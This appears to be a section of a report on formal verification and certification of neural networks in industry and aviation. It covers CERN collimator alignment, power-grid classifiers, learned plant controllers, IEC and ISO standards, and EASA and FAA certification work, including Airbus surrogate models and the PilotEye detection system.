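Another CERN network is used with the real machine. The LHC protects its superconducting magnets by using bent crystals to steer stray particles into an absorber. A crystal works only within a narrow range of angles. To find that range, operators rotate the crystal while two detectors record beam losses. The network labels each stretch of the recording as aligned, partly aligned or not aligned.

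In *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026) searched for realistic detector noise that would change these labels, but did not try to prove that none exists. Before passing each stretch to the network, the program subtracts the stretch's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Verifiers do not readily handle these steps, because the mean and standard deviation change with the noise.

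The search failed to change the label of 79.4% of 296 test recordings. Retraining on the noisy examples raised this to 86.2%. With twice as much noise, the figures were 39.2% and 57.8%. All of these are optimistic estimates, because a search can miss noise that would change a label. A second search program, run on the original network with the same noise limits, left 83.8% of labels unchanged, so it missed some changes that the first had found.

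Leaving out the preprocessing would have distorted the result far more. When the team altered the network's direct input with a standard method, only 9.5% of labels appeared to survive. Most of those altered inputs could never occur, because the preprocessing always produces a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. When the team checked the altered inputs against the real program and noise limits, 76.7% of labels survived. A verifier applied to the network alone would likewise reject many recordings because of impossible inputs.

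The team also found one noise pattern that changed the label from aligned to partly aligned across several consecutive stretches. This matters because operators look for a trend and would probably ignore a single odd label. A wrong label can make them stop at a poor angle or repeat a scan. They normally align the crystals with low-intensity beams, which limits possible damage, and a person makes the final decision. Fink and colleagues conclude that fully automatic alignment is still difficult.

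### Fault detection and remaining life

Many industrial neural networks monitor equipment without controlling it. In *Anomaly Recognition with Trustworthy Neural Networks*, Guidotti, Pandolfo and Pulina studied elevators, using 2,517 journeys from a Siemens simulator. One kind of network identifies the fault (a worn pulley, a damaged bearing or sliding), and another estimates its severity. Each network takes 187 measurements, scaled from 0 to 1, and has two hidden layers, with 32 and 16 units in the smallest network and 128 and 64 in the largest.

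Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson (2023), in *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis*, studied networks that estimate a battery's charge and a jet engine's remaining life. The battery network takes five measurements and the engine network takes 17, each over 30 time steps. An estimate passed if it provably stayed within 5% of the true charge, or within 10 units of the true remaining life. The table gives elevator changes as fractions of each measurement's range, and battery and engine noise as a percentage of that measurement's mean.

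| Network | Input change | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|
| Elevator fault type | 0.001 | 3 of 3 networks |
| | 0.01 | 2 of 3 |
| | 0.1 | 0 of 3 |
| Elevator fault severity | 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 | 0 of 9 checks |
| Battery charge, one measurement noisy | 1% to 10% | 100% of 100 time steps |
| Battery charge, all measurements noisy | 1% | 100% |
| | 2.5% and 5% | 0% |
| Engine life | Every level tested | 8% to 13% |

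Guidotti and colleagues treat the failed elevator checks as counterexamples, but they ran their verifier in an incomplete mode, so some of these networks may be robust. A sensor fault, such as a reading stuck at zero, could easily fall outside the changes they tested.

The share of battery estimates proved drops from 100% to 0% between two noise levels, probably because noise widens the range of possible estimates by a similar amount at every time step. Pal and colleagues also report how much of that range overlaps the permitted range. At 2.5% noise on all measurements, the overlap was 74% but no estimates were proved, and the second result is the relevant one for a safety argument.

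For the engine network, the share proved was 13% at every noise level when noise was added to a single measurement at a single time step. This suggests that most of the network's estimates were outside the permitted range even without noise. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that the network does not follow the true remaining life well. They evaluated one simulated engine, and left out noise on all measurements at all time steps because it required too much computation. Aviation certifiers face similar questions about Collins Aerospace's networks for estimating the life of aircraft parts.

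### Power grids

A grid operator must know whether the system could survive the sudden loss of any one line, a requirement called N-1 security. Conventional simulation is slow, so researchers have trained neural networks to label operating points as safe or unsafe. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, presented what they believe were the first formal guarantees for such networks.

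They gave each ReLU unit an on–off variable, as Dutta and colleagues did to choose insulin doses, and wrote the network as linear inequalities. Suppose a unit has input a, which lies between l and u (with l negative and u positive), and output z. The variable r is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z ≤ u·r, z ≤ a − l·(1 − r).

The first and third inequalities force z to be 0 when r = 0, and the second and fourth force z to equal a when r = 1. A solver then looks for the smallest input change ε that alters the label. Any smaller change provably leaves the label the same.

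The simplest example is a standard test grid with nine connection points, called buses. The neural network has three layers of 50 units and takes four inputs: the outputs of two generators and a wind farm, and one varying load. The load ranges from 0 to 200 MW and the wind output from 0 to 300 MW, so a result of ε = 0.05 would mean that the network's label stays the same for changes of up to 10 MW in the load and 15 MW in the wind output, in any combination with similar changes in the generators.

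Finding ε took 5.5 seconds on average. When the team removed 80% of the network's weights and retrained it, the time fell to 0.3 seconds, and test accuracy dropped only from 98.3% to 97.8%.

Proving that a network's label stays the same throughout a region does not show that the label is correct. The original network classified 11 of 1,174 unsafe test points as safe, and a proved region around one of those points would have the same label throughout, even though it is wrong for at least part of the region. For the grid, unlike for camera images, engineers can calculate the correct label for any operating point. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis use this to sort the counterexamples. If the grid becomes unsafe at the new point, the network is right to change its label. If not, the point exposes an error, and the engineers can add it to the training data.

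In 2020 the two researchers, with Guannan Qu and Steven Low, extended the method to neural networks that choose how much each generator should produce. They computed the worst violation of a generator or line limit that the network could cause anywhere in its input range. On grids of up to 300 buses, the proved worst case was up to ten times as large as the worst case found by sampling. The worst errors occurred at the edges of the training range, and training on a wider range than the network would face in use reduced them. If the analysis shows that the network can overload a line by at most 5 MW, for example, an operator could lower the line limit given to the network by 5 MW and run the analysis again.

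These networks learned from simulated grids with simplified equations, and are research prototypes.

### Learned controllers that ran real plants

The best-known learned controllers in industry were put to use on real equipment without a published proof. In 2018 DeepMind and Google announced that a system of deep neural networks was directly controlling the cooling of several Google data centres. Every five minutes the system read thousands of sensors, predicted how possible actions would affect energy use, and chose the permitted action with the lowest predicted use. Google reported average energy savings of about 30%.

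Several ordinary safeguards protected the data centres, in an arrangement close to runtime assurance. The system discarded actions when its predictions were too uncertain and checked the rest against limits set by the operators. The local control system checked them again before carrying them out. Google also restricted the system to a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed. Operators could switch the system off at any time, returning the cooling to its conventional rules.

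In early 2022 the Japanese company Yokogawa let a learned controller run part of a JSR chemical plant for 35 days. It adjusted the valves of a distillation column, which operators had done by hand because conventional controllers could not manage the task. ENEOS Materials, which took over the plant, adopted the controller for regular use in 2023. The controller's learning method, FKDPP, uses kernel functions rather than neural networks, so the verifiers described so far would not apply to it directly. The public accounts describe no formal proof. Operators can take over the valves, and a plant's shutdown system works independently of whatever sets them.

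The process industry's safety standard, IEC 61511, helps explain why a proof was unnecessary. It does not let engineers assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, however good the controller is. The shutdown system must provide the rest of the protection. If it fails one time in 200 when needed, the two systems together would allow an accident about once in 2,300 years.

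That arithmetic still depends on how often the controller drives the plant to its shutdown limit. If a network did so once a month, the same shutdown system would fail to prevent an accident about once in 17 years. A proof that the network keeps the plant within its operating limits could help rule out such frequent shutdowns, although engineers could not use it to claim a failure rate below the standard's limit. For companies, the more immediate benefit might be fewer unplanned shutdowns.

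### What industrial safety standards say

*Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (Fink, Adiego and colleagues) reports that IEC 61511 does not consider neural networks for safety instrumented systems, such as shutdown systems, but gives no reason. This is probably partly because the standard is old, as the current edition dates from 2016. The standard also expects engineers to trace each part of a safety program back to a written requirement, which nobody can do for individual trained weights.

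The more general standard behind it, IEC 61508, also offers manufacturers little support for using neural networks. The list of software techniques in its 2010 edition recommends against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at safety integrity level (SIL) 2 and above, though this does not cover every possible use of a network. The standard grades safety functions from SIL 1 to SIL 4. For functions that rarely have to act, SIL 2 means failing on fewer than one demand in 100.

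Three newer documents deal with networks more directly:

- **ISO/IEC TR 5469** (2024) discusses AI in safety functions. It sorts AI technology into three classes, according to whether existing safety standards are enough, additional methods could fill the gap, or no adequate method is known. As a technical report it gives information and sets no requirements.
- **ISO/IEC TS 22440** is its planned successor. It is a technical specification, which can set requirements, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples.
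- **ISO/IEC 24029** concerns the robustness of neural networks. Its second part, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods to assess robustness. It does not decide how robust a particular product has to be.

Fink and colleagues' review reports that TR 5469 and ISO/IEC 24029, like the automotive document ISO/PAS 8800, recommend formal methods for high-risk systems. It also describes the workflow they suggest, in which a safety engineer derives a requirement from a risk analysis, a control engineer turns it into precise limits, and a formal methods specialist translates those limits into a property that a verifier can check. The three may have to repeat this several times. In the cooling-tower study, for example, "the mode should be robust" became a property that no useful controller could satisfy. A control engineer might have noticed this when setting the limits.

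Such a recommendation does not make a proof compulsory. None of the industrial studies above reports a safety-rated product with a neural network certified by an independent assessor, although such a product may exist.

What any such certificate shows about a network depends on its scope. Assessors can certify the chip or operating system that a network runs on without examining the network's outputs. They can also certify a machine in which a network detects people but the certificate relies on a conventional laser scanner to perform the safety-rated stop. Only a certificate that assigns the network its own safety function and integrity level would show that an assessor had accepted evidence about the network. Even then, the evidence could be statistical rather than a formal proof. By the same calculation as for the taxiing runs, about 300 realistic demands without a failure would support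 the SIL 2 limit, which is feasible for many machines.

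## What aviation certifiers have accepted

Aviation regulators have looked more closely at proofs about neural networks than have the authorities that approve cars, medical devices or industrial machines. The European regulator, EASA, co-wrote a report on such proofs in 2023, and Airbus has tried them on networks that predict stress in aircraft parts. How much a proof could count towards an approval depends first on the rules for ordinary airborne software.

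### Levels, tracing and credit for proofs

Engineers first work out the worst effect a software failure could have. That effect determines the software's design assurance level, which sets how many objectives of the standard DO-178C the developer has to meet. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that both EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accept DO-178C as the definitive means of compliance for airborne software.

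| Level | Worst effect of a failure | DO-178C objectives | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every statement, every decision, and each condition's separate effect on a decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every statement and decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set amount of code |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

DO-178C relies on tracing each requirement to code and back. Suppose a requirement is "warn the pilot when another aircraft is within 500 feet". A programmer implements it with a line that compares the measured range with 500, and a record links the two. These links help engineers find requirements that were never implemented and code that no requirement calls for. Engineers then write tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code those tests exercise. Any code the tests miss points to a missing test,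 a missing requirement or unwanted code.

DO-333, a supplement from 2011, lets developers use formal proofs for part of software verification. A proof can replace some reviews and tests if the method is sound, its notation has an exact mathematical meaning, and the developer justifies every assumption. The developer must also show by other means what test coverage would have shown, including that the requirements are complete and the code contains nothing extra. If the proof covers only the source code, the developer needs further evidence to link it to the compiled program. Some tests on the real hardware are still necessary. Airbus had replaced some tests of A380 software with proofs before the supplement existed. Formal proof is therefore familiar to aviation authorities, but those proofs concerned code that people had written from requirements.

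### Why a trained network does not fit

A network trained to give the 500-foot warning might have thousands of weights, none of which corresponds specifically to the 500-foot figure. The code that runs the network is a few loops of multiplication and addition, which stay the same whatever the network has learned. Cofer, of Collins Aerospace, concludes that the tracing objectives are irrelevant to networks, because neither the weights nor the lines of code represent design choices that engineers can trace to a requirement.

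Test coverage also stops being useful for neural networks. At level A, a line of code that warns the pilot if an aircraft is "within 500 feet and approaching" needs at least three tests, to show that each condition can change the result on its own. In a network, every input passes through every layer. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test can therefore achieve 100% coverage, and this would be true even if the network had been trained on the wrong data.

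SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a 2021 gap analysis, explains why existing standards cannot reliably cover AI and lists the concerns a new standard must address. The main proposal for filling the gap is learning assurance, EASA's term for planned evidence that a trained model does its intended job. It adds objectives for the training data, the training process and the finished model.

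Cofer suggested starting with networks of low criticality or low complexity. At level D, engineers can largely treat software as a black box and test it against its requirements, so the inside of the network matters less. For a network with only a few numerical inputs of known range, engineers may be able to justify the claim that it has no unintended behaviour, even at level A, using formal methods, ordinary mathematics or extremely dense testing. The ACAS Xu networks nearly fit this description, but camera networks do not. Cofer did not expect complex networks to meet the objectives yet.

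### ForMuLA and the bearing estimator

EASA and Collins published *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA) in April 2023. Its test case was a deep convolutional network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance staff would use the estimates on the ground. A wrong estimate might lead them to leave a worn bearing in place, but the network has no direct control over an aircraft.

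*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2023) expresses requirements for a neural network, such as stability and monotonicity, as mathematical properties. The network's inputs are condition indicators (measurements related to a bearing's wear) taken over a window of time.

Stability is local robustness for a numerical estimate. For a set of readings x, a property of this kind has the form

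|N(x′) − N(x)| ≤ ε for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ δᵢ.

For example, if the network estimates 200 hours and ε is 20, the estimate has to stay between 180 and 220 hours for every permitted change in the readings.

Kirov and colleagues apply monotonicity to the sequence of values an indicator takes within a time window, rather than to the estimate as a function of one reading. An engineer might require that the estimate never rises when signs of wear grow more steeply across the window.

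Both requirements should hold for every input the network could receive in service. Proving this directly was too hard to do efficiently, so the team checked local versions of the requirements around the points in its test dataset. It combined abstract interpretation, a family of bounding methods that includes interval arithmetic, with simulations that search for counterexamples.

The resulting proofs cover small neighbourhoods around recorded bearing histories. With ten inputs scaled from 0 to 1, a box that lets each vary by 0.05 in either direction fills 10⁻¹⁰ of the input space, and a thousand such boxes fill at most 10⁻⁷. Most possible inputs may never occur in a real bearing, so the argument depends on how well the test data represent real wear. Kirov and colleagues left to future work the evidence that local checks can substitute for global ones and a bound on the resulting error.

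EASA's summary of ForMuLA reports that formal and statistical methods gave concrete evidence on data quality, stability, robustness and intended behaviour. It gives no pass rate for the properties. It also states that the "scalability and applicability" of the tools need further development, especially for models with many inputs.

ForMuLA was a research partnership, and EASA did not approve the estimator through it. An approval would apply to a particular version of a product with a defined use, a safety assessment and evidence for every applicable objective. According to EASA's summary, the report recommends no specific methods or tools and is meant to motivate opportunities "from a theoretical perspective". Cofer described more ambitious aims for Collins, which wanted to propose formal methods as an anticipated means of compliance for key objectives and to position itself as a leader in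 the field. Even if EASA agrees that a method suits an objective, each applicant still has to show that its own proof is good enough.

### Airbus's stress-prediction networks

Airbus has studied surrogate networks, which imitate slow engineering simulations. Airlines often base structural maintenance on the assumption that all aircraft in a fleet have undergone similar stress. A fast estimate of the stress on each aircraft's parts would let them plan maintenance for each aircraft separately.

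*Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues, 2024) tested networks that take 216 load values and predict 81 stresses. Airbus had previously checked stability by sampling random changes to an input. With 216 load values, a box of permitted changes has 2²¹⁶ (about 10⁶⁵) corners, so sampling can reach almost none of them.

The property lets every load change by up to 5% and limits how far each predicted stress fᵢ may move:

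- by at most 1, if |fᵢ(x)| ≤ 10;
- by at most 5% of |fᵢ(x)|, if |fᵢ(x)| > 10.

A prediction of 100 must therefore stay between 95 and 105, and a prediction of 4 between 3 and 5. The limits come from Airbus's structural experts and have an odd drop just above 10. A prediction of 10 may move by 1, but a prediction of 12 by only 0.6.

The team checked 1,000 test points in three steps:

1. An attack program searches for permitted load changes that push any of the 81 outputs past its limit. If it succeeds, the network is unstable at that point.
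2. For the remaining points, CROWN computes linear bounds on the outputs. If they all stay within the limits, the property holds.
3. A complete verifier settles whatever is left.

| Training | Refuted by the attack | Proved by CROWN | Proved by the complete verifier | Time, all three steps | Time, complete verifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 passes through the data | 442 | 554 | 4 | 17 s | 267 s |
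| 500 passes | 448 | 529 | 23 | 320 s | 1,091 s |

Running the methods in sequence saved a lot of time, and the attack found every violation. But the networks were unstable at about 45% of the points, which would be a poor result for a finished product. Ducoffe and colleagues describe the networks as research prototypes, less mature than the versions Airbus was then developing, and say that such analyses were helping to improve the later models.

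A network can violate the property and still be correct. Suppose one load adds 60 to a stress and another subtracts 40, for a total of 20. If the first contribution grows by 5% and the second shrinks by 5%, the total becomes 63 − 38 = 25. That is a 25% change, and the property allows only 5%, so a network that reproduced the physics perfectly would fail. Running the original simulation on the counterexamples would show which violations are real errors, just as the power-grid researchers recalculated the correct label for each of their counterexamples.

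In *Robustness Verification*, a talk on the same subject, Ducoffe (2024) added the requirement that surrogates be partially monotonic, meaning monotonic in only some of their inputs. This could catch a network that is stable but has learned a physical effect in the wrong direction.

### What MLEAP found about the tools

EASA's larger research project on approving machine learning, MLEAP, ran for two years. According to EASA (2024), it aimed to identify concrete means of compliance for learning assurance. The contractors were Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE, and Numalis, which develops software for checking neural networks. The summary of the consortium's *MLEAP Final Report*, dated May 2024, carries a disclaimer that it expresses the contractors' opinion and does not commit EASA.

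The consortium compared three kinds of evidence. Empirical methods include field trials and expert judgement, and statistical methods measure performance on test data. The table summarises the consortium's ratings, which were judgements made in advance rather than measured results.

| Question | Empirical methods | Statistical methods | Formal methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the training algorithm stable? | Not suitable | Suitable | Not suitable, probably too large |
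| Is the trained model stable? | Limited confidence | Suitable | Suitable |
| Does the model have bias or high variance? | Poorly suited | Suitable | Poorly suited |
| Does it handle rare situations? | A few catastrophic scenarios | Suitable | Together with statistics |
| Which states can the system reach? | Not suitable | Not suitable | Suitable |
| Does the method scale up? | Needs people | By sampling | Locally |

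The consortium concluded that engineers can mostly prove only local properties, except for some networks with few inputs, and that most of the tools were still academic. The tools' academic status could matter as much as the limits on what can be proved, because existing aviation rules generally require evidence that a program is reliable if a developer uses its result in place of tests. Tools have given wrong answers in the yearly verification competition, so an authority would have reason to want that evidence. The consortium recommended combining methods to cover as much of the input space as is practical.

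It also looked at generalisation bounds, mathematical limits on how much worse a model may perform on new data than on its training data. EASA's concept papers include an objective to quantify such bounds. On the aviation test cases, the bounds were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones.

### European rules up to December 2026

EASA sorts AI systems into three levels. Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems work with people under human oversight, and Level 3 systems act with little or no human involvement. These levels are separate from the letters that rate software criticality, so a Level 1 system can still be critical if a pilot is likely to act on its mistakes.

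Concept Paper Issue 2, from March 2024, covers the first two levels. EASA writes in the foreword that the paper "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance", but applicants can use it to prepare for certification, and EASA can refer to it in the documents that set a project's conditions. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that formal methods, runtime monitors and automatic test generation are "being explored as acceptable means of compliance" under this framework. Ducoffe and colleagues make a stronger claim, that EASA's earlier concept paper advocates formal methods. The more cautious wording fits the framework better, because an applicant can also support a robustness claim with extensive testing.

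EASA's first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, followed on 10 November 2025. It contains general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and responds to the EU's AI Act. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general specifications to individual areas of aviation.

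On 3 June 2026 EASA released Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper, with comments invited until 12 August (EASA, 2026). It adds Level 3 systems, AI based on explicit rules and symbols, and reinforcement learning, which includes controllers trained by trial and error like those in the racing-car study.

Industry is writing its own standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, gives a publication target of June 2026. At the time of the presentation, the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft in late October 2026, with a new target of 31 December.

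| Document | Status | Formal methods |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper Issue 2 | Usable guidance, not a rule | Suggested as one option |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal, responses to comments pending in September 2026 | Absent from EASA's 2026 overview |
| Proposed Issue 3 | Draft, consultation closed in August 2026 | Absent from EASA's announcement |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft in late October 2026 | Absent from the committee's 2025 presentation |

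The overview in the table is a paper that EASA (2026) presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September. It describes AI assurance in terms of requirements, validation, robustness testing and monitoring, and suggests asking applicants how they verified that a model generalises and is robust. Applicants could offer a proof as part of their answer. Short overviews can leave out methods that the full documents allow, so the absence of formal proof from them does not mean that EASA or the committee has rejected it.

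Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept only applications whose machine-learning parts are below levels A and B and are trained offline on labelled examples. The first edition of ED-324 also goes no higher than level C. These limits exclude some of the networks that verifiers handle best. Developers of TCAS, the older collision-avoidance system, must build its core software to level B, so a small network that took over that job would probably be too critical for the new rules, even with a complete proof.

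The draft standard also requires developers to show that a trained model keeps its performance when it is moved to the aircraft's software and hardware. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, developers have to assess the integrated system to do this, not just each software or hardware item alone. A proof about the trained model would likewise have to be shown to hold for the system on board, with an allowance for rounding errors.

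### The FAA's approach

The FAA has started from individual applications instead of a general framework. Its 2024 roadmap, as Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it, favours using existing processes wherever they work and starting with low-risk uses. It distinguishes "learned" AI, whose weights stay fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation, and limits initial approvals to learned AI.

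For a new technical question, the FAA and an applicant can record in an issue paper how the applicant will show compliance. Collins used an issue paper for a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. In this function, a compact network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins chose the function partly because it is level D and the pilot makes the decision.

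Collins gave the FAA descriptions of the network, its operational design domain, and its training data and process, along with test results on accuracy and reliability. The FAA then approved an issue paper setting out the agreed method, which can apply to several kinds of equipment. The published list of evidence contains no formal proof, although Collins had already worked on ForMuLA. At level D a proof would probably have added little, since the FAA could accept testing.

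The project established only that the FAA and a company could agree on a method for a low-risk function. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, make the broader claim that it showed new machine-learning algorithms "can be certified under existing processes". Their paper does not name an approved product that uses the network.

For future applications, the FAA has described characteristics of a trained model that applicants should turn into requirements. These characteristics include the model's precision, its expected error, the completeness of its data, and its sensitivity, meaning how much the output changes when an input changes. A stability proof bounds the worst-case sensitivity within the region it covers. The FAA has also objected that ED-324 focuses on the development process rather than the finished system. Formal verification examines the finished network, so it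 may suit the FAA's approach well if the proof also applies to the software that runs on the aircraft.

### Overarching Properties and a level A runway system

The FAA and NASA are considering a different basis for approving software that existing standards do not fit. It consists of three Overarching Properties:

- **Intent:** the defined behaviour is what the aircraft and its users need.
- **Correctness:** the product does what its definition requires in all foreseeable operating conditions.
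- **Innocuity:** anything in the product beyond that definition causes no unacceptable harm.

A network proof fits best under correctness. It cannot establish intent, because the specification can be wrong, as with ACAS Xu property φ2. Innocuity is hard to show for a network because engineers cannot separate the weights that produce required behaviour from those that produce something extra, so they would have to bound the outputs or protect the aircraft from them.

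*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) applies the three properties to a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centre line after touchdown. The team, mostly from GE Aerospace, wrote the report for the FAA. They had earlier developed their arguments on a level D case, where a failure would have only minor effects. They assumed level A for the runway system because its failure could be catastrophic.

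The design has three cameras, each connected to its own perception unit. A filter in each unit rejects unusual images, and a network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from the rest. The flight management system combines the three results and sends commands to the autopilot. The safety assessment traces hazards down through this structure. "Incorrect steering" can result from misleading position data, which the network can produce when it misreads a tilted or noisy image. In a second route, a sensor changes over time and the filter rejects its images, leaving the network with nothing to process.

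The example network was trained on about 179,000 public images from a flight simulator, collected at Stanford. Its creators had shrunk the images to 8 by 16 pixels so that the verifier Marabou could analyse the network, as in the taxiing proofs. The training images covered morning, afternoon, overcast and night conditions, but the network's average squared error was still four to six times as high at night as in the other conditions. If all three units run the same network, darkness could cause errors in all three at once, so having three cameras would not help much.

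This is a research prototype of a safety argument. The report states that it is not FAA policy and concludes that the method needs further work before it is robust and practical. Another FAA-hosted report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), also describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems confidently, but the research it covers ended in September 2024.

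### PilotEye

PilotEye is probably the best-known attempt to certify a more critical network. The Swiss company Daedalean developed it with the American avionics manufacturer Avidyne. A neural network searches images from a forward-facing camera on the aircraft for other traffic, including gliders and birds that don't transmit their position. The system alerts the pilot, who decides what to do.

Avidyne applied in December 2021 for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a change to an existing aircraft design. The FAA leads the process and EASA validates it at the same time, according to Future Transport News' *Artificial Intelligence for Flight Control and Situational Awareness*. The expected certification date has moved repeatedly. Warwick reported in *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* that Daedalean expected certification by the end of 2024 or early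 in 2025. By June 2025, AIN's *Situational Intelligence* (2025) gave the expected date as the end of that year. The goal was level C, and two of four audits were complete.

AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye*, published in October 2025, reported that the third audit had begun that summer. Usually, the first two audits examine the plans and the development work, and the third examines the verification evidence. The article also reported that Destinus, a Dutch maker of unmanned aircraft, would buy Daedalean and use its technology in unmanned flight systems. It does not say whether the purchase would affect PilotEye's schedule.

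The public evidence consists of testing and control over changes to the software. Daedalean collected training video on flights over different regions. The network's weights stay fixed in operation, and the company tests each update before maintenance staff install it. Daedalean also stresses that the same input always produces the same output. This helps investigators reproduce a fault, but a network can still miss the same glider every time.

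The helicopter version, Ailumina Vista, has undergone more than 1,200 hours of flight tests and extensive simulation, according to SourceHere, a marketing page. If no dangerous failure occurred in those hours, they would show with 95% confidence that such failures occur less than once in 400 hours under the same conditions. For large aircraft, the usual limit for a major failure is about once in 100,000 hours, and showing that by flight testing alone would take about 300,000 hours without one. The regulators therefore need other evidence too. The public accounts mention no formal proof about the network, but the applicants' certification files may contain much more than those accounts do.

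AOPA wrote in October 2025 that no safety-critical AI technology had been certified for civil aviation. Bezzecchi and colleagues had expected the first formal approvals under EASA's approach by the end of that year. A search of 2026 news found no report of a certificate for PilotEye, and EASA's September 2026 paper mentions no approved onboard system. AOPA's statement was therefore probably still true in early December 2026, but the evidence is weak because a certificate for one piece of equipment might get little coverage.
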